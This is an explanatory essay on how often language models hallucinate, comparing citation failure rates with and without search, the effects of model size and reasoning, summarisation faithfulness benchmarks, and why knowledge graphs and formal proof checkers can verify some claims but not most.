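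The marking is strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if one year or page number is wrong, and partial support counts as no support. A true claim can also fail if the model attaches it to the wrong source. Two postgraduates labelled just over 120 research claims by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 97% of decisions about whether a source was real and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The figures for support are therefore approximate.

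### What search fixed

Claude Opus 4.5 with search did best, and its average failure rate was half what it was without search:

| Share failing | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
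| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The gains were largest in research and medicine. With search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. Search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a non-existent or mismatched source from 38.6% to 7.0%. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These overlap, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the source failures from all failures leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't establish:

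| Research claims | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or mismatched | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Real source, unsupported claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Supported | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

With search, both models almost stopped citing invented papers. But GPT-5.2 still cited real papers for claims they didn't support almost as often as it did without search. Because it cited many more real papers with search, the proportion it miscited fell from about 66% to 49%.

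Some of these failures may still be memory errors. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model might see a title and a short extract, then fill in the paper's findings from its parameters. The difference between the two models may have a similar cause. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, which are easier to open and read, while GPT cited more research papers.

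Fan and colleagues suggest that titles and function names appear all over the web, while the details of a paper or a function usually appear only in the full text. Robertson and colleagues make the same point about albums and their record labels.

### Size, reasoning and follow-up questions

Without search, larger models failed less often than smaller ones in the same family. The failure rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. In the Claude 4.5 family, it was 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. The companies don't publish parameter counts, but the order of size within each family is fairly safe to assume.

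Most of GPT-5's gain came from law and programming. In medicine, the failure rate was 95.3% for nano, 92.7% for mini and 92.8% for the full model, so size barely helped with the details of clinical guidelines. Search reduced Opus 4.5's failure rate in medicine by 56 percentage points. The newer GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 by 13 points on average, about the same as the gap between nano and GPT-5.

Reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered the average from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

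Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning creates more risk because it leads to longer, more detailed answers. GPT-5.2 did cite more sources at higher effort (920 different ones, up from 647). But the judge samples at most five claims per reply, so longer answers would raise the failure rate only if their claims were riskier, not just more numerous.

In law, research and medicine, failures became more common in later replies. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found some direct evidence in the research conversations, where 34 of the 166 incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first replies reappeared later. For Opus 4.5, only 10 of 256 reappeared, too few to explain much of a rise. The follow-up questions are another likely cause. The model that writes them is told to be specific, and specific questions tend to require rarer facts. Failures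 became less common in programming, where follow-ups narrowed the task to fixing one function or handling one special case.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

A separate part of the study used 350 short questions to test when models decline to answer. Some asked about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Others asked about invented ones, such as which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, an artist who doesn't exist. In both art and research, models declined less often and gave more false answers when the subject was real but obscure than when it was invented.

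Fan and colleagues think an obscure subject leaves enough of a trace in training to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. This explanation fits Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name could trigger an answer. The result seems to conflict with that of Dasu and colleagues, whose models usually wrote code for non-existent npm packages, but the tasks differ. A request for code assumes the package exists, and the model can write most of the program without knowing anything about the package.

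The finding matters for search because many systems let the model decide when to look something up. The model most needs to search when a subject is real but obscure. If slight familiarity with a subject is enough to make the model answer, it may skip the search in those cases.

### When the text is already in the prompt

A cleaner test supplies everything the model needs. In data-to-text generation, a model turns a small record into prose. Given a restaurant's name, type of food and location, for instance, it should write a sentence with those facts and no others. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, fine-tuned 19 models from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families for this task, using five datasets. The title is easy to misread, because inconsistency went down as models grew. The curve that usually fitted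 best was

$$\text{inconsistency} = C e^{\beta x} + D,$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters, evidently in billions, and $\beta$ was between −1.8 and −0.6. With $\beta = -1$, a 1-billion-parameter model has 37% of the first term left, and a 3-billion-parameter model has 5%. After that, almost all that remains is $D$, which no increase in size removes. Mahapatra and colleagues put the levelling-off at about 3 to 4 billion parameters.

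By contrast, when Llama had to recall facts from memory in Smith, Shock and colleagues' test, it was still improving between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. A model that only has to restate supplied facts doesn't need parameters to store them, so it makes sense that extra parameters stop helping at a much smaller size.

The evidence is limited to old models of at most 13 billion parameters and to short texts. Four automatic detectors scored the output and no human checked it, so part of $D$ could be the detectors' mistakes. In some cases on the restaurant and video-game datasets, inconsistency instead rose with model size when the models used the most likely wording rather than drawing words at random.

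Summarisation leaderboards test current models on longer texts. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, launched a new version of its leaderboard soon after Gemini 3 Pro was released in November 2025. Vectara tells models to summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, using only the text provided and inferring nothing. Its detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

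Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. So a model can be good at hard problems and still write unfaithful summaries. Strong reasoning models may add inferences that the instructions forbid, but the launch results don't test that. A longer summary also has more chances to fail, because one unsupported statement could be enough to fail it.

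Automatic hallucination detectors can be wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), whose code Vectara hosts, develops a new one to address the limitations of existing detectors. The new detector is a judging model guided by examples that people have labelled. The paper still finds that models add unsupported or contradictory material when they have the relevant text.

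A model can also invent something that the document leaves out. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests this with 204 questions about a figure that a long document doesn't contain. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%. In closed-book tests, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher hallucination rate than Opus 4.8. *HALC-Bench* is small, but the contrast suggests that a model's tendency to hold back when a document lacks the answer is separate from its tendency to do so when answering from memory.

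Google's FACTS benchmark scores models separately on memory, search and supplied text. At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6% from memory, 73.2% with search and 62.1% with supplied text, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. These scores suggest that working from a supplied document is difficult in itself. Each part has its own questions and marking, so the higher search score doesn't mean that searching works better than having the document.

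### Which errors come from memory?

Search removes nearly all wrong answers to short factual questions, so most of those errors come from memory, as do most invented references. But a web page helps equally whether the fact was missing from the training data, was lost, or was stored but not recalled. These results therefore don't distinguish between Chiang's compression explanation and Calderon and colleagues' "lost keys" explanation.

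Unsupported statements in a summary have a cause other than missing knowledge, because the evidence was in the prompt. The same is true when a model is asked for a figure that a document doesn't contain and invents one. In both cases, the model had the information it needed to avoid the error but used it badly. Training that rewards answering over leaving a blank could explain the invented figure, but it explains a distorted summary less well, because the model could have given an accurate summary instead.

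The claims models make about real papers in HalluHard fall between these cases. A model without the full text has evidence that the paper exists but must still rely on memory for its details. The published rates don't show how many of these claims would be right if the model had read the whole paper.

Supplying a source reduces the model's dependence on memory, but memory can still interfere. In Zhang and colleagues' overshadowing experiments, a common association outweighed a word in the question. A strong association could distort a summary in the same way.

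### From a database query to a citation check

A web page is still text that a model has to interpret. Structured evidence leaves less to interpretation, which is part of the appeal of Marcus's call for explicit records. Suppose someone asks where the actor Robin Williams was born, and the system can query a knowledge graph, a database of triples like those Hron and colleagues used:

1. The system identifies the subject. A writer of books on design is also called Robin Williams, so it needs the actor's unique identifier, not just the name.
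2. It chooses the relation "place of birth".
3. The database finds the matching triple and returns "Chicago", or returns nothing if it has no match.
4. The model puts the result into a sentence.

The third step follows fixed rules, and its result comes from a record that anyone can check. The other steps can still go wrong. A model might choose the wrong Williams, or add a birth date that wasn't in the result. The last step is data-to-text generation, where even the larger models made some errors. A program can compare the finished sentence with the record, as Ackermann and Emanuilov's "Licensing Oracle" does, but only for facts that someone has entered.

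Checking a citation involves more judgement. HalluHard's judge extracts a claim and its source, then searches for the source and compares the details, which catches an invented paper or a wrong year. It then downloads the text, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words that seem relevant. A model checks whether those words support the claim. If the evidence is insufficient, the system can search again, up to five times.

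Finding the source is fairly mechanical, but deciding whether it supports the claim requires reading, so the judge agreed less with humans about support. Reading is slow for people too, and the two postgraduates needed around ten hours for their 120 or so claims. Even a correct verdict that a source supports a claim doesn't establish that the claim is true, because the source can be wrong.

### What a proof checker adds

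A formal proof checker doesn't have to judge whether a text supports a claim. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language in which the theorem and every step have an exact meaning. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and accepted results. Claude may have generated any number of false steps along the way, but the checker wouldn't accept one just because it was well written.

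The checker would accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement from the intended one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the verifiers compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof relied on no extra unproven assumptions.

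A bug in the checker could still let an error through, so the verifiers used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verifiers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

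All this took about a day. Nobody yet fully understands the proof, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand all of its arguments. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's trust in Claude or on how often Claude hallucinates elsewhere.

### Why most factual claims have no such checker

Programming comes closest to mathematics in how easily errors can be checked. In one of HalluHard's examples, a model calls `pandas.read_jsonl`, a function that the pandas library doesn't have. Running that line produces an error at once, so catching the mistake doesn't require a judge or a web search. Running the code would presumably expose many of the inventions in Opus 4.5's failed programming replies too. But a program can run and still do the wrong thing, and attackers can register package names that models tend to invent, so a package's existence doesn't show that the model was right to use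 it.

Logic can't determine a person's birthday. Software can check a claimed date against a register if a searchable one exists, but registers have errors and gaps, and for most people and events the relevant record is private or missing.

Many claims also lack an exact meaning. Whether "the drug is safe for older patients" is true depends on the dose, the patients' other illnesses and how much risk counts as safe. Someone has to settle those questions before a program can look for an answer, and two competent doctors might settle them differently. A medical guideline may also give conditions that a one-sentence summary leaves out, so checking a citation requires judging how much the omission matters, even after the right document has been found.
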